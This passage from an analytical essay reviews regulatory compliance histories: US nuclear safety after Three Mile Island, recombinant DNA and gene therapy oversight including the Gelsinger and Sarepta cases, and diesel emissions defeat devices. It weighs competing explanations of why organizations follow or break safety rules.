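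Much of what went wrong was nevertheless legal. The NRC's quality rules covered only equipment it classed as "safety-related", which did not include the relief valve. The Kemeny Commission, the inquiry chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a very large pipe. Yet a 1974 study for the NRC's predecessor had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. Based on the study's figures, an accident like this one was to be expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) that American plants had completed by 1979.

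The Commission's explanation closely fits the definition of a low-stakes period. After years in which nuclear power had hurt no member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". The Commission judged that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, and the Commission examined one utility and the NRC closely but not the industry as a whole. The better evidence that other utilities were no different comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews. His *Hostages of Each Other* describes nuclear safety practice before the accident as generally appalling.

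### How the tightening worked

The accident at Three Mile Island made the danger of nuclear power visible even though it probably killed nobody. The Commission estimated that it would cause 0.7 future cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. But officials had discussed a mass evacuation, families had fled, and the utility faced a bill of one to two billion dollars.

The NRC held back new operating licences while it drew up requirements. Utilities had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. They had to rewrite emergency procedures, review the layout of control rooms, train operators on simulators and put someone trained in accident analysis on every shift. The agency required evacuation planning for ten miles around each plant, up from two miles at Three Mile Island before the accident.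 It had recently begun stationing inspectors permanently at plants, and it now extended this practice to every site.

Before the end of 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta that sets standards above the legal minimum and checks whether its members meet them. Its inspection teams include engineers on loan from other utilities, who know where to look because they run similar plants. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the industry but not the public. Every chief executive attends its annual conference, according to a presentation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In a closed session there, INPO's president shows them how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. James Ellis, a former head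 of INPO, lists "tough language", confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account.

Rees's title explains why utilities would submit to this. After 1979 every utility believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a stake in how the worst-run utility performed. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News's *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, made the same argument about oil, that an industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". Most utilities were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes.

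Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, was the hardest test of the arrangement. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors there to shut down, after finding that operators slept on shift, played video games and fought with rubber bands. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA). TMIA is hostile to the utility, but the chronology quotes INPO's own papers, which show that INPO knew a great deal about the plant's problems. Its evaluators had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in the conduct of staff, and Pate had told the utility's chief executive that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

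Private criticism did not work on an executive who was willing to ignore it. INPO returned that October and found that the company had done little tangible to address the responsibility of its senior managers. By the spring of 1988 both the president and the chairman had gone, and the reactors stayed shut until 1989. INPO's share of the credit is hard to judge. Its pressure helped to remove the management, but it acted with full force only after the government had closed the plant and the whole industry could see why. The episode also shows that eight years after Three Mile Island, a crew could still be about as careless as any before the accident.

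### Did the reactors become safer, and why?

Unplanned shutdowns are a useful measure because most begin with a scram, a sudden halt of the chain reaction that strains equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, *Learning by Accident*, 1996). The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985, or between five and six per reactor. By 2007 the average per reactor had fallen nearly tenfold. Safety systems had to start about a tenth as often as in 1985, and workers were exposed to about a sixth as much radiation.

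These are large improvements, but the series begins six years after the accident and shows a long decline rather than the sharp break that the reset view predicts. David and colleagues, who also cover the earlier years, estimated how likely a running reactor was to have an unplanned outage, given how long it had already run. They found that this risk fell after Three Mile Island, which supports the reset view's timing but doesn't show that the accident caused the improvement.

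Many American reactors were new in the mid-1980s, and new reactors shut down more often while crews find the faults. Some of the troubled plants later closed, which would improve the average even if no one's conduct changed, as the disposition view predicts. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment, but the NRC began regulating more strictly at the same time as state commissions began refusing more often to let utilities recover their operating costs from customers. A utility that has to pay for its own breakdowns has reason to prevent them, whatever it thinks about safety. The fall in workers' radiation exposure is better evidence of care, since lower doses don't directly earn revenue.

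The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. American reactors ran for roughly 400 reactor-years before the accident and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the risk never changed and exactly one such accident happened in those 4,900 reactor-years, the chance that it would fall in the first 400 is about 8%. An unchanged risk is therefore unlikely, but one accident cannot rule it out.

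Some observers at the time doubted that the regulator had reformed. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, argued that the NRC had left the industry to regulate itself. It quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure", and a commissioner who warned in 1985 that the chance of another severe accident within twenty years was about even. No such accident occurred, but this is only weak evidence against the pessimists, because the forecast was only about 50%.

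Every American utility faced the new rules, INPO and the harsher treatment of costs within the same few years, so there are no unaffected plants for comparison. The accident probably caused much of the improvement, partly through fear and partly through financial pressure, and experience probably explains some of the rest.

### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a cavity the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and over several years the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water there, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

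The NRC had come close to finding the corrosion earlier. In August 2001, after other plants had discovered cracked nozzles, the agency asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then agreed with the company on mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense had strongly influenced that decision. The delay did little harm in itself, since it added only some weeks to years of corrosion, but it suggests that the regulator was willing to postpone a safety inspection to save a company money.

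There is a good case that Davis-Besse was one bad plant. Inspections elsewhere found cracked nozzles but no comparable hole. FirstEnergy paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution over misleading statements to the NRC about its inspections. Davis-Besse had also lost all its feedwater in 1985, which makes three serious episodes in 25 years, under changing owners. A disposition that persists that long in an organization, even if not in its people, is hard to reconcile with the reset view.

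Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the NRC had regarded Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer and had therefore inspected it less and asked it fewer questions. INPO's visiting engineers had not stopped the corrosion either. Because both bodies oversaw every other reactor in the country in the same way, Davis-Besse is best read as a lagging plant that exposed a general fault in enforcement. The industry's better record had become a reason to look less closely. Operating practice had improved at most plants and stayed improved, but the suspicion that the Kemeny Commission had asked for, an attitude that would "continually question" whether the safeguards were enough, had weakened.

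### The overhaul ordered in 2025

That suspicion is now at issue across the whole industry. On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its rules by the end of 2026 and made it government policy to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. The ADVANCE Act, passed with bipartisan support in 2024, had already called for more efficient oversight by the agency. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) approved a cut of about 38% in the hours of its routine safety inspections, citing in part "sustained industry performance". *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes the changes in detail.

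| Part of the inspection programme | Before | After the 2026 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | At least two at each plant | The same |
| Engineering inspection | About 280 hours a year | One team inspection every three years |
| Inspection of how a plant finds and fixes its own problems | Every two years, four inspectors | Every three years, two inspectors |
| Cybersecurity inspection | Every two years | Every three years |
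| Security inspection as a whole | | About half the resources |

The change to engineering inspections went further than the NRC staff's proposal of a combined 175-hour inspection every year. The inspection of how plants fix their own problems had produced more findings than any other. Staff wanted to fold it into smaller yearly checks, but the commissioners kept it in reduced form. Inspectors will also record fewer minor findings. That may save effort on trivia, but a plant's file will look cleaner from 2026 onwards even if nothing at the plant has changed, so anyone comparing records from before and after the change will have to allow for it.

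The rules are also changing. Martucci (2026), in *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*, reports a 339-page proposal that would reduce the reporting of non-emergency events and allow more flexible control room staffing. Another proposed rule, open for comment until 17 December 2026, would end the mandatory review of licence renewals by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, a newsletter for investors, welcomes this as removing a bottleneck for 85 renewals. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the panels that fund the agency, counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They objected most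 to a plan to set fixed thresholds for radiation doses instead of requiring plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

Supporters of the overhaul reasonably point out that there is far more evidence of safe operation than in 1979, that inspectors' time is limited, and that a regulator that never relaxes anything gives a plant no credit for doing well. But Davis-Besse also looked like a good performer, which weakens their argument. Nobody yet knows how the cuts have affected safety. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC took 71 of its more serious enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 73 the year before, but those figures predate the new inspection programme.

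The 1979 reset of rules and enforcement lasted a long time, but the government is now openly loosening part of it through legal procedures. INPO remains, though Peach Bottom suggests that its criticism has the most effect when a strict regulator backs it. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC what decline in performance would make it restore a requirement it had removed. The commissioners have ordered a review of the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin, but corrosion like that at Davis-Besse takes longer to become visible.

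## Genetic engineering and gene therapy, from voluntary rules to a patient's death

The nuclear rules that American regulators are now relaxing followed a frightening accident, but scientists wrote the first rules for genetic engineering while the danger was still hypothetical. They began relaxing those rules within three years because the danger they feared had not appeared. Of the older technologies, genetic engineering began most like AI, since AI companies also made voluntary commitments before any law required them.

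### Rules before any accident

In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford University, proposed an experiment to Janet Mertz, a graduate student. The plan was to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, then put the combined DNA, known as recombinant DNA, into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. He telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment, and Berg dropped it.

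The worry returned in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to splice genes into bacteria. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments until they could better judge the hazards. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The organizers invited 150 people, most of them biologists, including 16 reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the day it closed, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research.

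NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They specified what kind of laboratory each experiment needed and limited which vectors researchers could use (a vector is a small piece of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium). The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for a federal bioethics commission, found no violations of the moratorium and only two of the guidelines that replaced it. The moratorium was easy to keep, since it lasted about seven months and most of the people it restrained had helped bring it about. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists obeyed at first because they feared the hazard, and later because they feared that a breach would turn the public against their work. Congress was considering strict laws, and scientists who expected a scandal to lead to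 them had reason both to follow the guidelines and to keep quiet about breaking them.

### An uncertified vector in San Francisco

In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which would be the first mammalian gene cloned. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich heard by telephone that NIH's committee had approved pBR322, a vector that colleagues there had built. The committee's approval was only a recommendation, and NIH's director still had to certify the vector. Ullrich apparently did not know this and started work.

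On 4 February Ullrich and his colleagues learned that pBR322 was not certified. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had for at least another month. The university's biosafety committee later said there was "no satisfactory explanation" for this. In March William Rutter, who headed the department, telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director. Rutter testified years later that they conducted the call so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and cloned the gene again with a vector that NIH certified in April. His superiors announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

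The NIH office that ran the guidelines heard about it only in September, when a reporter for the journal *Science* called. Inquiries by the university and NIH led to no further action. If Rutter's account of the telephone call is right, this was tolerated noncompliance, because a senior official knew in March and could have started an inquiry but did not. The breach endangered nobody. NIH certified pBR322 in July, after tests showed it was among the safest vectors available, and Cook-Deegan describes the vector Ullrich switched to as less safe.

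The researchers' conduct after the breach looks worse than the breach itself. The university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents, and in 1995 a federal judge found that the published gene data, which the patent application also relied on, had come from pBR322, although both the publication and the application named the certified vector. The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with a Senate subcommittee. The evidence included notes that Howard Goodman, who led the research with Rutter, wrote after telephoning the biotechnology company Genentech in March 1977: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge relied heavily on an expert for Lilly, Walter Gilbert, whose laboratory had competed with the university's. But the university's expert agreed with Gilbert that one of the published sequences was very unlikely to have arisen twice by chance.

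The university disputed these findings and appealed. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used", but reversed the ruling of misconduct because neither the wrong label nor the breach of NIH's guidelines mattered to whether the invention deserved a patent. The university still lost its claims in the insulin patent because it had not adequately described the human gene, but twenty years after the breach, nobody had received a formal penalty for it.

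Compliance at UCSF seemed to erode quickly, from an honest mistake to knowing use to a false account. Leniency cannot explain why the researchers carried on in February, because no official had yet let them off. The race for the gene, and the money Goodman was already discussing with companies by mid-March, explain it better.

A case at Harvard from the same months shows that attitudes can be a poor predictor of conduct. Charles Thomas, who had helped to write the guidelines, called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no agreement on file for his experiments, the press and the Senate took an interest, and NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout and that the agreement was missing because of bureaucratic confusion. He had misled Harvard's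 biosafety committee to hurry its approval, but this did not breach the guidelines.

### Martin Cline's patients

The other violation that Cook-Deegan counts was deliberate. Martin Cline, head of haematology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), hoped to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In May 1979 he applied to the university's ethics committee, which has to approve research on people. The committee reviewed the proposal for fourteen months, and all four outside experts it consulted thought the experiment was premature.

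In July 1980, before the committee had decided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, both with the blood disease thalassaemia. The committee turned him down the day after he finished. He had told the hospital in Israel and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. When an ethicist at NIH asked about rumours of the experiments, Cline denied them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October.

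This time there were real penalties. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily while it investigated. He later resigned as head of his department. NIH ended several of his grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' findings to new applications. Israel's health ministry, which had learned of the treatment from the press, was more forgiving. Its acting director called the treatment an attempt to cure a dangerous illness, according to JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering*. Both patients lived for more than a decade longer on a different treatment, and nobody has shown that the genes helped or harmed them.

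Cline's department had already clashed several times with UCLA's ethics committee, which is the kind of early sign the disposition view predicts. But historians know about those clashes because of what Cline did next, and nobody has counted the departments that clashed with their ethics committees and then obeyed them.

### The danger that did not appear

By then the case for the guidelines was weakening. Biologists had shown that organisms exchange genes in nature, and the bacteria used in experiments had proved less dangerous than people feared. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) records several major revisions to the guidelines between 1979 and 1983, made because the risks were lower than scientists had expected. Congress passed none of the bills. In 1991 NIH also stopped overseeing the release of modified organisms into the environment,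 where the supposed risks to the public had not materialized either.

The UCSF breach therefore cannot show whether lax compliance at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes. People had believed the stakes might be high, but they turned out to be low, and nobody knows how the same laboratories would have behaved around a dangerous organism. Some early rules guard against hazards that do not exist, and breaking one of those is weak evidence of recklessness.

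The good record of other scientists is also uncertain. One of the two known violations came to light through a reporter and the other through rumours among researchers, so there may have been more. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect, scientists would probably have broken them more often. If so, loosening a rule as evidence comes in can help keep scientists complying with the rules that remain.

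### Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy was different because it put altered genes into people. After the Cline affair, NIH's advisory committee took on the review of such experiments, and from 1990, when modern trials began, it examined each proposal in public. By 1995 it had recommended 113 of them. Most trials had become routine by then, and the harms people had feared at the start had not appeared. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, had to authorize every trial anyway. NIH stopped reviewing routine proposals one by one in 1995 and dropped the requirement for committee approval in 1997.

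A panel that NIH had commissioned to assess gene therapy reported in December 1995 that companies were using trials to attract investors. It called for stricter scientific review and warned against overselling, according to Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. The panel also judged that "significant problems remain in all basic aspects of gene therapy".

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy in September 1999. Doctors gave him a large dose of an adenovirus, a common virus, altered to carry the missing gene. He died of multiple organ failure four days later, on 17 September. NIH presumed his death was the first directly caused by gene transfer in ten years of trials.

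In January 2000 the FDA halted all eight of the institute's trials. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* quotes the agency's finding of "numerous serious deficiencies" in how the institute had monitored the study. *Jesse Gelsinger*, a personal web page and so a weak source, lists the main ones. The researchers had treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was too high for him to qualify. They had failed to report serious side effects in two earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment.

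The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had led to the death. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* quotes Kathryn Zoon, a senior FDA official, as saying that the agency did not know what effect the deviations had had, "but they're important". The unreported side effects may have mattered most, since a prompt report would have given the FDA a chance to pause the trial. James Wilson, the institute's director, owned stock in the company developing the therapy. The university later paid the government $514,000, and in 2005 Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on research with human subjects.

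### 39 reports out of 691

Gelsinger's death led NIH to write, in October 1999, to about 70 investigators who were using the same or a similar method and ask for their safety data. Overdue reports began to arrive. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a news digest from the time, counts 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen, so only 39 (5.6%) had been reported as the rules required. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, also gives 39 and says the events occurred in the seven years before Gelsinger's death. The usual figure is therefore sound, though people often misread it.

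A serious adverse event is a death or grave illness during a trial, whatever caused it. Many gene therapy patients were already very ill, so the 691 events are not a count of people harmed by gene therapy. The FDA required rapid notice only of events that were serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment. NIH required immediate notice of every serious event, but its guidelines did not define the term. A researcher could therefore comply with the FDA's rule and still break NIH's.

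Confusion explains only part of the noncompliance. Some companies and investigators had begun to mark their reports confidential, which kept NIH's committee from discussing them in public. The committee objected to this at a meeting on 2 and 3 September 1999, two weeks before Gelsinger died. NIH had not seen the missing reports, so it did not knowingly tolerate most of the noncompliance. But it knew that some people were withholding information, and someone should have asked why trials full of very sick patients had produced only 39 prompt reports in seven years.

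Failing to report was so common in gene therapy that knowing in 1998 that the Pennsylvania institute was late with its reports would have been almost no help in judging whether it was more dangerous than others. Ignoring the trial's own limit on ammonia was stronger evidence of danger. The disposition view also explains such a widespread failure poorly, because it depends on some laboratories being more careful than others. A likelier explanation is that nobody enforced the rule, and that the agency could withhold grants but had no legal power to stop a trial.

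NIH had relaxed its oversight in 1995 and 1997 partly because the feared harms had not appeared, yet its system for detecting harm was getting about one in eighteen of the reports it should have received. Full reporting might have changed nothing, since many of the reports would have described the patients' underlying diseases, but NIH's officials could not know that. NASA's engineers saw the damaged seals and misjudged them, whereas noncompliance in gene therapy kept much of the evidence from the officials deciding whether the stakes were still low.

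### How long the reset lasted

In November 1999 the FDA and NIH agreed that the FDA would pass on the reports it received. In July 2000 an NIH working group recommended that no patient enter a trial until the advisory committee finished its review, and that the two agencies agree on a single set of reporting rules. Until then researchers could enrol patients before the committee had discussed the trial. The group's members disagreed about whether NIH should receive adverse-event reports, and some thought doing so only duplicated the FDA's work. Three others warned that something was "seriously wrong" across the field, beyond "one man or one institution", and wanted more public information. NIH tightened its guidelines along the lines the majority proposed.

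It is harder to say whether reporting improved. The rush of late reports shows that investigators had the information and would send it when NIH demanded it, but not that they kept reporting promptly once the attention had passed. Only a second audit of trial records could settle that, and no well-known audit has repeated the count of 39 in 691.

The way researchers handled later harms is somewhat encouraging. The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* describes a field that had become cautious. Two children in a trial for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia in 2002 and 2003, and their cases became public. A promising haemophilia trial stopped after patients had apparent immune reactions. These cases suggest that researchers were watching for harm and acting on it, although harms that nobody reported would not appear among them.

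NIH's extra layer of oversight lasted less than two decades. In 2019 the agency stopped registering gene therapy trials and collecting their adverse-event reports, and left both tasks to the FDA. As in the 1990s, it reasoned that experience had accumulated and that two agencies were doing one job. The change did not return oversight to its 1998 state, because the FDA's own reporting rules are legally binding and the FDA continued to examine the risks. In September 2021 its advisers spent two days on the harms of therapies that use adeno-associated virus, a smaller virus than the one Gelsinger received, according to CGTLive's *Addressing Adverse Events in Gene Therapy*. But the change ended NIH's role in telling other researchers and the public when something went wrong in a trial. The FDA generally cannot fill that role, because the law requires it to keep most information about a trial confidential.

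### Sarepta in 2025

That gap became visible in the summer of 2025. The American company Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy that uses an adeno-associated virus to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys boys' muscles. By June, two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving it, and on 24 June the FDA announced that it was investigating. That month a 51-year-old man also died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus to treat a different muscular dystrophy.

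On 16 July Sarepta told investors that it was cutting 500 jobs, dropping most of its work on the second disease and adding a prominent liver warning to Elevidys, but it did not mention the third death. The trade publication BioCentury reported the death late the next day, and the company's shares fell by about a third. Sarepta said it had informed regulators and the trial's investigators in good time. Fierce Biotech's *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death* quotes the chief executive, Douglas Ingram, as saying that the death was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand", though one analyst on the call thought it highly material.

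On 18 July the FDA suspended Sarepta's trials for the second disease, withdrew a designation it had granted the company's virus technology a month before, and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company refused, which WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called highly unusual. By 22 July, however, the company had paused shipments, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). On 25 July the FDA said it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy on 7 June, according to Sunny's *US FDA investigates third death after treatment with Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys* (2025). Three days later the agency said that the therapy had not caused his death, and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could still walk.

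If Sarepta's account is accurate, the government heard about the death in the trial promptly, which was the step that failed in the 1990s. Other patients and their families learned of it about a month later, from the press. Under the arrangements that ended in 2019, most investigators would have had to report such a death to NIH as well, and NIH could have made it public. Patients deciding whether to take Elevidys in early July had an obvious interest in knowing, although Ingram argued that the dose and manufacturing in the trial were different and that Sarepta had already disclosed the risk to the liver.

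Sarepta broke no rule by refusing to stop shipments, since the FDA had asked and not ordered. But it refused after three deaths from liver failure had made the danger obvious, when the reset view would predict a quicker concession. The company held out for a few days, with its main source of income at stake and some families still wanting the treatment. A year later, Elevidys was still on the market, but its sales were falling and competitors were on the way (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

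## Diesel makers and emissions cheating, 1973 to the present

The NASA and gene therapy cases include too few episodes to show whether a bad record reflects the organization or its circumstances at the time. Car and truck makers have longer records. Since 1973, American regulators have accused them of cheating on exhaust tests, and several companies have settled such cases more than once. If carelessness is a lasting trait of a company, as the disposition view holds, it should show up in these records.

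Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The pollution shortens lives, but the harm is spread across millions of people, and nobody can identify the person a particular truck killed. This makes the danger less visible than a nuclear meltdown. Diesel has never had an equivalent of Three Mile Island, and it was the discovery of the cheating that shocked the public.

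### How an engine passes the test and pollutes on the road

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell an engine until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate of conformity, which depends on a laboratory test. The test measures the engine's exhaust as it runs through a fixed pattern of speeds and loads. A defeat device is a part or software that weakens the pollution controls in normal driving but not during the test.

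Diesel makers usually cheat to improve fuel economy or save money. Injecting fuel slightly earlier makes a diesel engine more economical, but the fuel burns hotter and produces more NOx. Newer engines also clean the exhaust after it leaves the cylinders, which takes costly equipment and often a fluid that the driver has to refill.

The law allows an engine to reduce its emission controls in some conditions, such as when it might overheat, if the manufacturer describes the feature to EPA and the agency accepts it. Regulators call any such feature an auxiliary emission control device. Hiding one is itself a violation, so many of the later cases concern what a company told the agency as well as what its engines emitted.

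### Volkswagen's first settlement

The early devices were mechanical. On 23 July 1973, EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with switches that turned off pollution controls at low temperatures. According to The Independent, Volkswagen acknowledged selling 1973 models with the switches, about 25,000 cars by EPA's estimate, and settled for $120,000, or less than $5 a car, without admitting wrongdoing.

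Volkswagen's next American penalty was also small, a $1.1 million fine in 2005, according to *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules*, a list kept by the consumer group Center for Auto Safety. The company had failed to tell EPA promptly about defective oxygen sensors on at least 329,000 cars, according to the agency's *2005 Volkswagen of America Settlement*.

In 1973, Chrysler faced an accusation similar to Volkswagen's. General Motors paid $45 million in 1995 over defeat devices in 500,000 Cadillacs, and Honda and Ford both settled in June 1998. From this record alone, nobody could have predicted that Volkswagen would be the one to cause the largest emissions scandal in history.

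### Seven makers at once

In October 1998 the government settled with almost the whole heavy diesel industry. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) names Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault's truck business and Volvo, which together held 95% of the American market. They had sold about 1.3 million engines with software that kept emissions within the limits on EPA's 20-minute test but let the engines emit up to three times as much NOx on the highway. The excess in 1998 alone came to 1.3 million tons, or 6% of all the NOx from cars, trucks and industry that year.

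The emissions test imitated stop-and-go city traffic. Margo Oge, who ran EPA's office for vehicle emissions, explained that the engine's computer tracked variables such as time, speed and temperature. The engine ran cleanly as long as conditions resembled the test, but otherwise its NOx emissions doubled or tripled.

The makers paid $83.4 million in penalties without admitting that they had used defeat devices. The penalties were a record for an environmental case but came to only about $64 an engine. Spending on cleaner engines, repairs and research brought the total above $1 billion. Each settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998), the decrees required the makers to meet the 2004 standards by October 2002, fifteen months early. The makers also had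 to pass extra tests designed to catch new defeat devices.

The makers said the government had tolerated the practice. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, executives and a trucking lobbyist argued that EPA had known for years how electronic engines worked and had approved them anyway. Oge replied that EPA found out only in 1997, when one company's engine failed a test and the agency took a closer look in its own laboratory. EPA also began using "rovers", instruments that measure a truck's exhaust as it drives. Oge added that no maker had told EPA about the software.

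The makers had an obvious interest in their version, but some of the evidence for it predates the dispute. Transport Topics' *Evidence Grows That EPA Knew About Diesel Engine Test Flaws* (1998) describes documents from a 1994 meeting in Geneva, which EPA attended. According to them, the American test badly underestimated NOx at highway speed. Europe's vehicle manufacturers said at the meeting that they had warned as early as 1991 that makers would tune engines to the city test at the expense of highway emissions. The House Commerce Committee's 2000 report, *Asleep at the Wheel*, reached a similar conclusion. Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000) quotes the report's verdict that EPA had been "grossly negligent" and may have contributed to as many as 5,600 premature deaths. The committee's Republican chairman wanted to embarrass the Clinton administration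 in an election year, which is a reason to discount the phrase "grossly negligent" more than the documents.

EPA therefore had good reason to know that its test did not capture highway driving. It did not necessarily know that particular companies were exploiting this gap, so it more clearly tolerated a flawed test than noncompliant engines. The practice spread to 95% of the market, which fits the erosion view's prediction about rivals. Truck buyers care a great deal about fuel use, and a maker that kept its engines clean on the highway would have been selling trucks that used more fuel than its rivals' did.

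### What the seven did next

The 1998 settlement gave every maker a clear warning, a court order and closer supervision. Six of the seven later faced new emissions claims.

| Maker that settled in 1998 | Later cases, with the year of settlement or ruling | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Shipped over 590,000 engines without the correct controls (2011) | $2.55 million |
| Cummins | Several breaches of its 1998 decree (2006) | $950,000 |
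| | Shipped over 570,000 engines without exhaust-cleaning equipment (2010) | $2.1 million |
| | Defeat devices in over 630,000 pickup trucks and undisclosed software in about 330,000 more (2024) | $1.675 billion |
| Detroit Diesel | Sold 7,786 engines without a valid certificate (2016) | $28.5 million, about half of it for clean-air projects |
| Mack | Left 5,786 engines out of a clean-up programme that its decree required (2008) | $300,000 |
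| Navistar | Sold 7,749 engines without a valid certificate (2021) | $52 million |
| Renault's truck business | Joined the Volvo group in 2001; European cartel fine with Volvo (2016), an antitrust case | €670 million |
| Volvo | 8,354 engines missed the decree's early standard (2012, upheld 2014) | About $72 million |
| | Undisclosed controls in about 10,000 California engines (2026) | $196.5 million |

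The six-out-of-seven figure is weaker support for the disposition view than it looks, because many of the cases were minor or could have happened only to a company under a decree.

Cummins and Caterpillar shipped engines separately from the equipment that cleans their exhaust and relied on truck builders to fit it. This was illegal but mostly harmless. The Justice Department's *Cummins Inc. Agrees to Pay $2.1 Million Penalty* says about 405 of the 570,000 engines reached customers without the right equipment. The department's *Caterpillar Inc. to Pay $2.55 Million Penalty* set off reports of a huge recall, which the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking corrected to 925 engines.

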